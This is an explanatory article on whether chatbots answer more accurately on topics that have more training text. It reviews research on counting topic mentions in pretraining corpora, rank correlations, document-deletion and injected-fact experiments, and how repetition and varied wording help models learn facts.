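# Why chatbot answers may be better on topics with more training text, and the evidence

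## The claim and the background it needs

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write by processing an enormous amount of existing text and code, called its training corpus. Many people who use or study chatbots believe that chatbots give better answers on topics that the corpus contains more text about. The amount of text about a topic in the corpus is called its topic density. If they are right, a chatbot should be fairly dependable on subjects that the web covers heavily and much less dependable on specialised ones, where a person may have nobody else to ask.

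If the claim holds, a chatbot is more likely to answer correctly about the charging speed of the iPhone 17 than about a fault light on a SIMATIC S5, a programmable logic controller (a rugged computer that runs factory machinery). Counterpoint Research's *iPhone 17 Global Best-selling Smartphone in Q2 2026* (2026) gives that phone 6% of world unit sales for the quarter, more than any other model, and reviewers, shops and owners have described it many times. Siemens, which makes the S5, ended the product's life cycle on 30 September 2020, and with it the supply of spare parts and repairs. Many units were still running at the time, including one at a Heinz plant in Wigan, according to Siemens' *The end of an era for automation* (2020). An engineer dealing with the fault light probably needs the answer more than the phone buyer does.

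Python and Slang are a similar pair in programming. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* lists Python among the six languages used for nearly 80% of new projects on GitHub, a very large public host of code. Slang is the private language of SecDb, the bank Goldman Sachs's platform for trading and risk management. A chatbot that can sort a table correctly in Python might make up commands when asked to do the same in Slang.

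Salazar (2023), in *SecDb Observability Journey*, counts over 200 million lines of Slang, written by more than 3,000 developers over some 30 years. But topic density depends on the text that reaches the training corpus, and code that stays on a bank's own servers presumably doesn't reach it. Wide use doesn't guarantee much training text either. Rockwell Automation ranks the installed base of its discontinued PLC-5 controller among the largest of any control platform, but also warns that engineers with the skills to work on it are becoming scarce.

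### How a language model learns

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, which can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. In the basic training loop that *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes, a program gives the model a passage without its last word, and the model returns a probability for each possible next word. The program measures how far those probabilities were from the actual next word, changes the model slightly so that this word would have received a higher probability, and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the word the model is trying to predict.

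Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Engineers program the SIMATIC S5 with STEP 5", STEP 5 being the software for that controller. At the last token an untutored model might give "7" a probability of 0.60, because STEP 7 belongs to the newer and more widely discussed S7, and "5" only 0.20. (The figures are invented.) The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true token:

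loss = −ln p(true next token, given the tokens before it)

Here the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If a small adjustment raises the probability of "5" to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

The numbers that the program adjusts are the model's parameters. A large model has many billions of them, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Together they determine how a string of input tokens turns into probabilities for the next one. Whatever the model retains of the sentence about STEP 5 consists of slight changes to a great many parameters, which are also used for many other sentences. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), for this to work, the text must vary enough to cover the relevant aspects of the language, and the model must have enough parameters to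 represent them.

The training loss gives a simple reason to expect the claim to be true. It is an average over the corpus, so a sentence that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that occurs once. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) state this more formally in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, where a fact's expected contribution to parameter updates is proportional to its share of the corpus. This argument doesn't establish how large the effect on answers is, but researchers have also measured how accuracy relates to the amount of relevant text.

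All of this describes pre-training, the first and longest stage. The resulting model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions, as *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains. It uses example instructions paired with good responses, as well as feedback on the model's own attempts. Its data are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pre-training corpus, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), and usually narrower in topic. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, says the model gets its factual information from pre-training, while the later examples adapt it to conversation and particular tasks.

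That division makes the pre-training corpus the natural place to count text on a topic. But some developers add a middle training stage with extra code, mathematics or other specialised material to increase the share of text on those subjects. A count of ordinary web pages would miss this extra material.

### Closed-book answers, thinking and search

A model answers closed-book when it has only the question and its parameters to work from. It can correctly say what the S5's fault light means only if it retained some information about that meaning from training and the wording of the question leads it to use that information. Topic density should matter most in this setting, because the information can only come from the training corpus.

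Many current models also generate intermediate text before the final answer, which developers call thinking. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards the successful attempts. A model can think and still answer closed-book, because thinking doesn't give it any documents. Thinking can help a model combine information already in its parameters, for instance by converting units or ruling out a part that would not fit. It should help much less with a fault code. Manufacturers assign these codes more or less arbitrarily, so a model can't work one out by reasoning if training left no trace of it in the parameters.

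A chatbot with search finds documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. This is a form of retrieval, which also includes searching private files. The amount of text on a topic then matters differently, because one good S5 manual may be enough if it is online and the search finds it. A public search engine would presumably find very little about Slang, so the bank would have to supply its own documentation.

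Chatbot products often mix these methods. A model may reason about what to look up, search, and then reason about the pages it finds, and the user cannot always tell whether a sentence came from a page or from the model's parameters. A test of the claim therefore has to hold the method of answering fixed, because high accuracy from a system with search is weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

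### Why text gathers on a few topics

People write about what other people want to buy, read, argue about or repair, and popular subjects attract still more writing. The result is very lopsided. The standard description of it is Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, which concerned words in the first place. Rank the words of a large text from the most to the least frequent, and the frequency of each is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

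frequency of the word at rank r ≈ C / r

where C is the frequency of the commonest word. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. An exact fit would put the second and third words at about 35,000 and 23,300, so the law is close for "of" and rather less so for "and". It is an observed regularity and not a theorem about language. Nobody has yet derived it rigorously, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes.

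Suppose the same rule held for documents about 1,000 industrial products, and the best-covered product had 12,000 documents. The second would have 6,000, the tenth 1,200, the hundredth 120 and the last 12. The top ten would account for about 39% of all the documents, an average of about 3,500 each. The bottom 900 would account for about 31%, or roughly 31 documents each. Most products would therefore be poorly covered, even though the top 100 would have about 69% of the documents.

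Counts from real corpora have this general shape. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of 215 countries and territories appear in the corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. France appears 211.5 million times, about three times as often as Brazil, which has about fifteen times the area. The number of documents per website is also uneven. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found that about 18,500 sites in a cleaned sample of the web had more than 1,000 documents each, while 14.7 million had fewer.

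Researchers call the many rarely mentioned items the long tail, with popular items at the other end. There is no agreed border between them. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering long-tail questions, picks a threshold and counts a question as long-tail if its subject appears less often than that. The choice of threshold matters because a count that is low for one kind of subject can be high for another. Luxembourg ranks far down the list of countries, but a controller with 6.8 million mentions would presumably be among the most written-about industrial products in the world.

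### What topic density is made of

The amount of training text on a topic includes several quantities. The number of documents is the easiest to count, but it can mislead badly. Siemens sold the S5 in about a dozen chassis styles, from the 90U to the 155U/H, with several processors for each. A thousand pages about the S5 might therefore include only two or three that give the memory limit of one processor. For a question about that limit, the relevant quantity is the number of times the training text states it. Each appearance of the fact is called an exposure.

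Exposures can also be near-copies. If 500 websites carry the same press release, a fact in it has 500 exposures but only one wording. Developers usually remove much of this duplication before training, so a count of pages on the live web can overstate how much text a model learned from. Wettig and colleagues, for example, used filtering and deduplication to cut 1.6 trillion tokens of raw web text to 200 billion. Other exposures differ in wording, as when the same fact appears in a table, a forum reply and a manual. How a text refers to its subject may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing models' knowledge back to their training text, distinguishes passages that name a person or thing explicitly from passages that refer to it in other ways.

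Agreement between sources is another factor. Every competent text about the S5 will connect it with STEP 5, but reviewers who measure a phone's battery life differently will publish different figures, and more reviews will not resolve the difference. Where accounts conflict, a model may keep the dominant one and leave out the rest, which *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) calls epistemic myopia. Pages that repeat a mistake also add to topic density, but they presumably make the answer worse.

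Even a popular product can have little training text if it is new. The iPhone 17 went on sale in September 2025 and became the world's best-selling phone, but a model whose training data ended that spring could have learned only rumours about it. Badhe and colleagues call such material the "New Tail". They use "Forgotten Past" for older topics with little presence on today's web, which may well include the S5 controller, launched by Siemens more than 40 years before its retirement.

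### Three versions of the claim

The claim that chatbots give better answers on topics with more training text could mean any of three things, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

The narrowest version of the claim is that a model answers questions about rarely stated facts less accurately than questions about often stated ones. A researcher can test this by counting how often each fact appears in the training text and asking the model about those facts. The result is only a correlation, since common facts might be easier for some other reason. But the claim can also be tested in a controlled experiment, where a researcher adds invented facts to the training text at chosen frequencies and checks which ones the model can later state.

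The claim about topics is that a model does worse on a whole subject with little training text, such as the S5 or Slang, than on one with a lot. This does not necessarily follow from the claim about facts. Users may ask about obscure details of a well-covered topic, and a model may be able to apply what it learned from related topics to a thinly covered one. For example, much of what it learned from Python and other languages could carry over to a programming language that rarely appears in its training text. Testing the claim about topics requires questions of similar difficulty on both kinds of topic, which are hard to get because people tend to ask specialist questions about specialist subjects.

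The broadest claim is about whole fields, for example that chatbots are better at consumer electronics than at industrial engineering because the corpus holds more text on consumer electronics. This requires a difference in accuracy, a difference in the amount of text, and some reason to think that the second causes the first. The difference in the amount of text is uncertain even in this example. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by subject, computer hardware, phones and other consumer electronics made up 2.1% of the text, and a category covering manufacturing, mining, agriculture, construction and utilities made up 1.7%. A common quality filter that favours educational pages reversed the order, changing the shares to 1.0% and 2.4%. The industrial category is very broad, and its text has far more machines and processes to cover. Still, if chatbots are better on phones than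 on factory equipment, the total amount of text in each field is a doubtful explanation. More plausible explanations include how that text is divided among individual products, how hard the questions are, and how much effort developers put into a field after pre-training.

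## Counting the text on a topic and comparing it with accuracy

Testing the narrow claim about facts requires a score for each question and a count of the relevant text. The count is harder to get because a corpus can contain hundreds of billions of words. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presented a workable method, which later researchers have copied and tried to improve.

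### From documents to a curve

They used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same poet. They ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training text of two families of openly released models. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each person, place or thing, they stored a list of the documents that named it.

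They then linked the entities in two sets of questions: TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the question's entity is Dante and the answer's entity is Florence. A document counts as relevant if it names both, on the assumption that such a document will often also state how they are connected.

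That assumption often fails for a single document. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something related to it. A count of 100 relevant documents may therefore include only about 33 that state the fact.

Next, the researchers grouped the questions by number of relevant documents on a logarithmic scale (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) and plotted the average accuracy in each group against the document count. The models saw four example questions with answers, then had to answer without looking anything up. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

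BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of relevant documents for every other model tested, from 125 million parameters upwards, and on a second question set, Natural Questions. All of these models are now several years old.

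Kandpal and colleagues also tried simpler counts of documents that name only the question's entity or only the answer's. Both counts correlated with accuracy over the whole set, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Apparently, a lot of text about a subject doesn't help with a detail that the text rarely states. This supports the narrow claim about facts better than the claim about whole topics.

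### What a rank correlation measures

Researchers often summarise such results with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 if two measures put items in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about industrial controllers, with 100 questions in each bin. (The figures are invented.)

| Relevant documents | Correct out of 100 | Rank by documents | Rank by accuracy | Difference d | d² |
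|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–100 | 32 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 100–1,000 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 45 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n = 5 bins, the formula gives:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90

The correlation can be 0.90 even when the amount of text makes almost no practical difference to accuracy. The formula uses only the order, so accuracies of 20, 22, 21, 23 and 24 would also give 0.90. Averaging also hides the variation inside each bin. If the calculation uses the 500 individual answers, marked right or wrong, the correlation between bin and correctness is only about 0.27. So average accuracy can rise fairly steadily with the number of documents while the count remains a poor guide to whether any one answer is right, such as the answer to an engineer's single question about a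 fault light.

### Deleting the documents

The curve shows only a correlation, and something other than the amount of text could explain it. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues changed the amount of text and kept the questions the same.

The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web text. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each bin and deleted every C4 document relevant to any of them, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a second model of the same size on what remained. They trained each model for one pass through its text.

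The second model was significantly less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did poorly, so the deletion made little difference. Each question's wording, difficulty and answer key were the same for both models, so they can't explain the drop, though any of them might help explain the original curve.

The comparison is flawed because the second model, with less text to go through, also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably made it slightly worse at everything. The researchers responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training would have hurt those too. They could have separated the effect of shorter training from the effect of deletion by also measuring the drop on questions whose documents were still in the corpus. Even so, shorter training seems unlikely to account for most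 of a large drop.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment deleted either all of the documents about a fact or none of them. It shows that the documents mattered, but not how much a model's accuracy improves when a fact appears in 100 documents instead of 10. It also provides little evidence about rare facts, because the first model seldom answered questions about them correctly.

### A forecast about rare questions

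Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to do well on rare questions (those from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents). Among the BLOOM models, accuracy on these questions rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match the accuracy of people or of a strong system trained for the task. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

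This forecast was about larger versions of BLOOM and assumed that only size would change. More recent results make it look too pessimistic. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The sixth tier consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 46.4% on this tier with thinking and 16.5% without. GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI doesn't publish, scored 67.4%.

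These questions differ from the ones BLOOM failed, so the scores don't test the forecast directly. But they show that models a tiny fraction of the predicted size can answer many obscure questions. Even the best models still scored only about 22–28% on the seventh tier, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

### Counting when the corpus is secret

Most developers of commercial chatbots don't publish their training text. Researchers can instead count text in a public corpus and assume that the unpublished one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-3, scaling up counts from a public collection of web pages. Their counts of relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five public corpora gave the assumption some support, with rank correlations between corpora of 0.87 to 0.97. But trivia questions are about things that many people have heard of. Counts may differ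 much more for an S5 manual, which could be in one corpus and missing from another.

Even a corpus from a model's own developer may not exactly match the model's training text. Many researchers study the OLMo models by counting text in Dolma, a public corpus released with them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that one widely indexed version of Dolma only approximates the text used to train OLMo 2.

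More often, researchers count something other than training text as a proxy for topic density. Wikipedia page views are a common choice. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used them in PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata (a free database of facts). Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, counted the Wikidata statements about each person or thing and set a separate long-tail threshold for each category. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six statistics, including page views, the number of statements and the length of the Wikipedia page. When the topic is a researcher, a natural proxy is the number of citations of their papers, and when it is a programming language, the number of public repositories.

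These proxies measure different activities. Page views depend on what people read, Wikidata statements on what volunteers and automated imports enter, and citations on what academics find useful. A count of repositories gives a ten-line exercise the same weight as a million-line system.

Two groups have compared proxies for the amount of training text on a topic with actual counts. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted how often the names of millions of Wikidata entities appear in Dolma. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did the same for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in OLMo 3's 7.4-trillion-token corpus. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that a model assigns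 to a name, on the theory that models assign higher probability to names that appear more often in their training text. This method is less direct, but it also works when the corpus is secret. Li compared computer scientists' citations with the share of models that could identify each scientist's field and name a piece of their work.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
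| Wikidata statements and mentions in Dolma | 0.26 | He and colleagues |
| Page views and mentions in OLMo 3's corpus, whole sample | 0.76 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| The same, common entities only | 0.41 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| The same, rare entities only | 0.10 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and the model's probability for the name, average of 22 models | 0.70 | *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* |
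| Citations and recognition of a researcher | 0.58 | Li |

Much of the 0.76 rank correlation for page views comes from how Mozafari and colleagues chose their sample. For each type, they drew 5,000 entities at random and kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. If page views sorted every entity into the correct half but ordered each half at random, the rank correlation over the whole sample would still be 0.75. Page views can evidently separate the very obscure from the very well known, but they are almost no help in judging which of two obscure things has more training text, which is often the comparison a niche user needs.

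The choice of proxy can also change which subjects count as rare. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found that how closely proxies agree varies by subject area.

Citation counts can also be a poor proxy for the amount of text about a scientist. Li found that many scientists with over 10,000 citations were not recognised by most models, while some with only a few hundred were widely recognised. The recognised ones tended to have their names attached to a popular tool. Computer scientists who had a Wikipedia page, or a tool with at least 10,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub, had recognition rates of 86% or more whatever their citation count. Li attributes this to the tutorials, blog posts and documentation that repeat the name of a tool's author, whereas a cited paper mostly adds entries to bibliographies. Li didn't count this text, so the explanation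 is still a hypothesis.

All these proxies apply to a subject as a whole, not to a particular fact about it. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention the year it opened. Li compared questions that ask for the name of a place or institution with questions that ask when it was founded or opened. For obscure subjects, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For prominent subjects, they gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time.

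### Direct counts in open corpora

With OLMo and a few other fully open models, researchers can count mentions of a topic directly in the training text instead of relying on proxies. An ordinary text search for 100 entities in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, took He et al. 20 hours. After they built a compressed index of the corpus, the search took 20 minutes.

Mozafari and colleagues also asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. The ranking correlated with the number of mentions at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, though the choice of extremes inflates these figures too. Among rare entities the correlations were 0.28 and 0.31, which are low but above the 0.10 for page views. This is decent evidence that models retain some information about how often a name occurred in training, but it doesn't show how accurate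 their answers are. A model can rank Luxembourg below France in popularity and still know the capital of both.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did measure accuracy, and counted more strictly than Kandpal and colleagues. They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 pages most likely to be relevant, kept those containing the text of the correct answer, and had another model check whether the passage answered the question. For example, one question asked who had won the previous year's women's college basketball championship. The corpus contained the answer, South Carolina, but in a sentence about a different team losing to South Carolina. With this check, the share of questions in the Natural Questions dataset that the corpus appeared to answer fell from 73.9% to 66.2%.

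In the models with about two billion parameters, closed-book accuracy more than doubled from questions with 1–5 confirmed pages to questions with more than 50. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and got fewer than 1% of the Natural Questions right by exact match. One 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 19.6% of the Natural Questions for which the search had found support, but only 0.8% of those for which it had found none. These results are correlational, and because the search stopped at 100 pages, a fact with 100,000 sources gets the same count as one with 100.

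Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used entity linking on the corpora of ten open models, including OLMo 2. In all ten, accuracy rose with the number of times the text mentioned the question's subject. When they held constant how often the text used the particular name in the question, the remaining correlation between total mentions and accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.15. Low correlations are expected here because they scored questions individually, as in the invented example above. They also dropped about 86% of their questions because the linker found no mention of the subject under the name the question used. Kandpal and colleagues likewise discarded questions with no relevant documents, so neither study's curves cover the rarest subjects.

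Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, checked 700 sentences from model answers. When a sentence's subject and object never appeared together in the corpus, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when the two appeared together at least 20 times. This is weaker evidence for an effect of training text than it looks, because a false sentence often joins two things that have no real connection, and such pairs would seldom appear together in any text. The count is useful for spotting errors, which is how Fan and colleagues use it, but it doesn't separate the effect of what the model learned from the effect of whether the sentence is true.

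### Could something else explain the link?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are harder, using Natural Questions that five people had answered. They scored one person's answer against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the test measured how easily they could find an answer, not whether they knew it. Models given the right paragraph also did better on the rarer questions. The rare questions were evidently not harder to understand, though the facts could still be harder to learn.

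*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) adds a little evidence from real exams. In biopsychology and immunopharmacology, the share of students who answered a question correctly had no clear relationship with how common the correct answer was in the corpora, relative to the wrong ones. Together with the deletion experiment, this makes difficulty a weak explanation for the curve on trivia questions, but difficulty remains a serious problem for comparisons between topics.

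A model's preference for famous names can also look like knowledge. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* warns that ordinary multiple-choice tests mix the effects of popularity with those of difficulty and plausibility. A model that guesses the most famous option will be right whenever the correct answer happens to be the most famous one.

Ambiguous names are a particular problem for rare subjects. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as subjects become less popular. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) gives the example "Who was cast in Jesus?", which could refer to several productions. *RPDR* attributes 24% of the errors it examined on two long-tail question sets to ambiguous questions. If a model answers about the better-known namesake, its answer is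 marked wrong even though it may know the fact about the rare subject. Simply counting how often the name appears adds to the problem, because the rare subject's count then includes text about its namesake.

Answer keys also tend to be worse for rare subjects. Li checked candidate questions drawn from Wikidata against the web and found that, for the most obscure questions, between a third and nearly half of the answers failed the check. If a model correctly answers half of a set of questions about rare facts, but the key is wrong for 20% of the questions, its measured accuracy will be about 40%, because it gets no credit for correct answers where the key is wrong. Some of the gap in accuracy between popular and rare facts may come from errors in the answer keys.

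Careful filtering reduces both problems. Li removed 89 of the original 1,400 questions, nearly all for ambiguity, and the size estimates based on leading models' scores changed by less than 5%. But filtering can remove the rarest subjects. Of 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, only 17,783 had more than a stub. Braslavski and colleagues left out the rest because their pages had too little text to check an answer against.

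Finally, a count can miss text that refers to a subject in other words. *LUMOS* (2026) defines its rarest entities as those whose exact name appears once in the corpus, but other passages may use a nickname or just "it". *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) allows for alternative names, but counts a fact only when both of its entities are in the same sentence. In *LMEnt*'s annotated corpus, hyperlinks provide 115 million of about 400 million mentions, so counting only hyperlinks would miss most of them. A method probably misses a larger share of mentions for subjects with many names, which would distort the comparison. If it missed the same share for every subject, their order would barely change.

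The name used in a question can also affect whether the model answers correctly. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B, an open model, for the occupation of the musician David Guetta, and it correctly answered "DJ". When they used Guetta's pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test on PopQA, the model answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of pairs that differed only in the name.

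Even the order of two names in a question can affect a model's accuracy. He and colleagues took about 1,000 married couples in which one partner's name appears at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's at most 1,000 times. They asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whether the two were married. It recognised 71% of the marriages when the famous partner was named first and 45% when the obscure partner was named first, although the number of relevant documents is the same for both orders.

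## How repetition in the training text teaches a model a fact

Researchers can measure how much each document about a fact helps a model learn it by adding invented facts to the training text. The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues doesn't measure this. Because an invented fact appears nowhere else, the researchers know exactly how many times the model has seen it. They also choose which facts are common and which are rare, so the rare ones can't be harder to learn for some other reason.

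Many of these experiments use invented biographies. A program gives each made-up person random details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, then puts them into sentence templates. As *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out, no fact in such a set follows from another, so a model that states one must have learned it rather than worked it out.

### What one exposure does

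Take the sentence "Engineers program the SIMATIC S5 with STEP 5" again. At the last token, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly higher. This number is the parameter's gradient. An optimiser, usually a version of a method called Adam, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplified account given by Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, one exposure changes parameter i by about

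−η × gᵢ / √vᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient from this fact, η is the learning rate (a small number that developers set), and vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradients that the parameter receives from all the text. For small steps, the loss on the fact then falls by about

η × (sum over all parameters of gᵢ² / √vᵢ)

No term in this sum is negative, so an exposure taken by itself makes the model more likely to complete the fact correctly. But the gain is usually small. Suppose the right token starts with a probability of 0.001 and needs 0.5 to be a safe first choice. Its log probability must then rise by ln 500, or about 6.2. If each exposure leaves a lasting rise of 0.2, that takes 31 exposures. (The figures are invented.)

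In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed models learning facts from repeated text. They took partly trained versions of OLMo with one and seven billion parameters, resumed training on the original corpus, and inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. They tried three schedules: one exposure, ten identical exposures 100 training steps apart, and ten exposures in different words. After each step they measured the log probability that the model assigned to the key phrase in a set of test sentences.

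The log probability jumped soon after the model trained on the passage. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several of its statements. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion, so longer training apparently doesn't make a model learn facts faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that large corpora help mainly because they repeat more facts more often.

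### Why the gain fades

After each jump, the log probability fell again. The parameters that changed also affect the model's predictions about other text, so the next training steps change them for reasons unrelated to the fact. Some of these changes happen to make the fact more probable, but together they tend to make it less probable by moving the parameters away from the values learned from it. Badhe and colleagues describe rare facts as producing sparse, erratic updates that later updates from common text often overwrite.

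Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain remained as training went on. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last peak, the remaining share fell by about

a × log(t₂ / t₁)

so a model loses about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. (The paper calls this a power law, though the equation is logarithmic.) The larger a is, the faster the fact fades. For the seven-billion-parameter model midway through its training, a was 0.25 after ten identical passages and 0.21 after ten reworded ones, measured on a sentence from the original passage. The identical passages had produced bigger jumps, but by step 2,000 the two schedules had left the model at a similar level.

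A model therefore retains a repeated fact if each new exposure comes before the gain from the previous ones is lost. If it comes later, the model more or less starts again each time, and the gains from the 31 exposures in the example above would never accumulate. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap that still lets gains accumulate. Training programs shuffle their documents, so a fact that appears ten times in a corpus of ten trillion tokens comes up only about once every trillion tokens.

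The learnability threshold is a hypothesis. Chang and colleagues estimated it by extending their fitted lines to the point where the model would retain nothing it had learned about a fact, and they warn that the true gap between repetitions probably varies with the type of fact. The gap also depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers used a sixteenth as much text per training step, the estimated gap, counted in tokens, was dozens of times smaller.

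Better-timed repetition can counteract some of the fading. *When to Review* (2026) uses a schedule borrowed from human flashcard learning to repeat the text that a model is retaining poorly. In tests on Wikipedia and code questions, this recovered older knowledge that ordinary continued training loses. A model can also keep part of what it gained from training on a fact after it stops answering questions about that fact correctly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching a model new facts in twenty successive rounds. For facts that the model could no longer answer questions about, the original statement still had a median 69% of the log probability it had gained.

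In two experiments, models learned facts more reliably when they saw them more often in training. Lu and Zhang mixed biographies of 20,000 people into web text, for a total of one billion tokens, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their model, which had 42.5 million parameters, rarely learned facts that it saw eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could complete rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts at different rates and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar curve for real trivia, and its match with these experiments makes it more plausible that the amount of text causes much of that curve.

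### One wording or many

A model can complete a sentence from its training text and still fail to answer a question about it. A fact is encoded if the model can complete a statement of it in a context like the one it learned from. The model recalls the fact if it produces it in response to an ordinary question, such as an engineer asking which software is used to program an S5.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested encoding and recall separately. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of these people and asked it about the other half. They kept the model and training settings the same and changed only the variety of the biographies.

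| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the six facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

With only one biography per person, in a fixed order, the model still encoded the facts. It predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time, given the preceding text. But even a much larger model, with 682 million parameters and 1,350 exposures per person, couldn't answer most of the questions.

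Wording matters because it affects what the model connects each fact to. If the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and subject of study, the model can predict it from all of that text instead of from the person's name. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal values at successive points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it was almost always correct. When the model had been trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier was almost always correct even before the biography had stated any of the facts. A question contains only the person's name, so the second model can recall the facts from it, but the first usually can't. The exception was the birth date,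 which came right after the name in the fixed biographies, and the model trained on them answered 33% of birth-date questions correctly.

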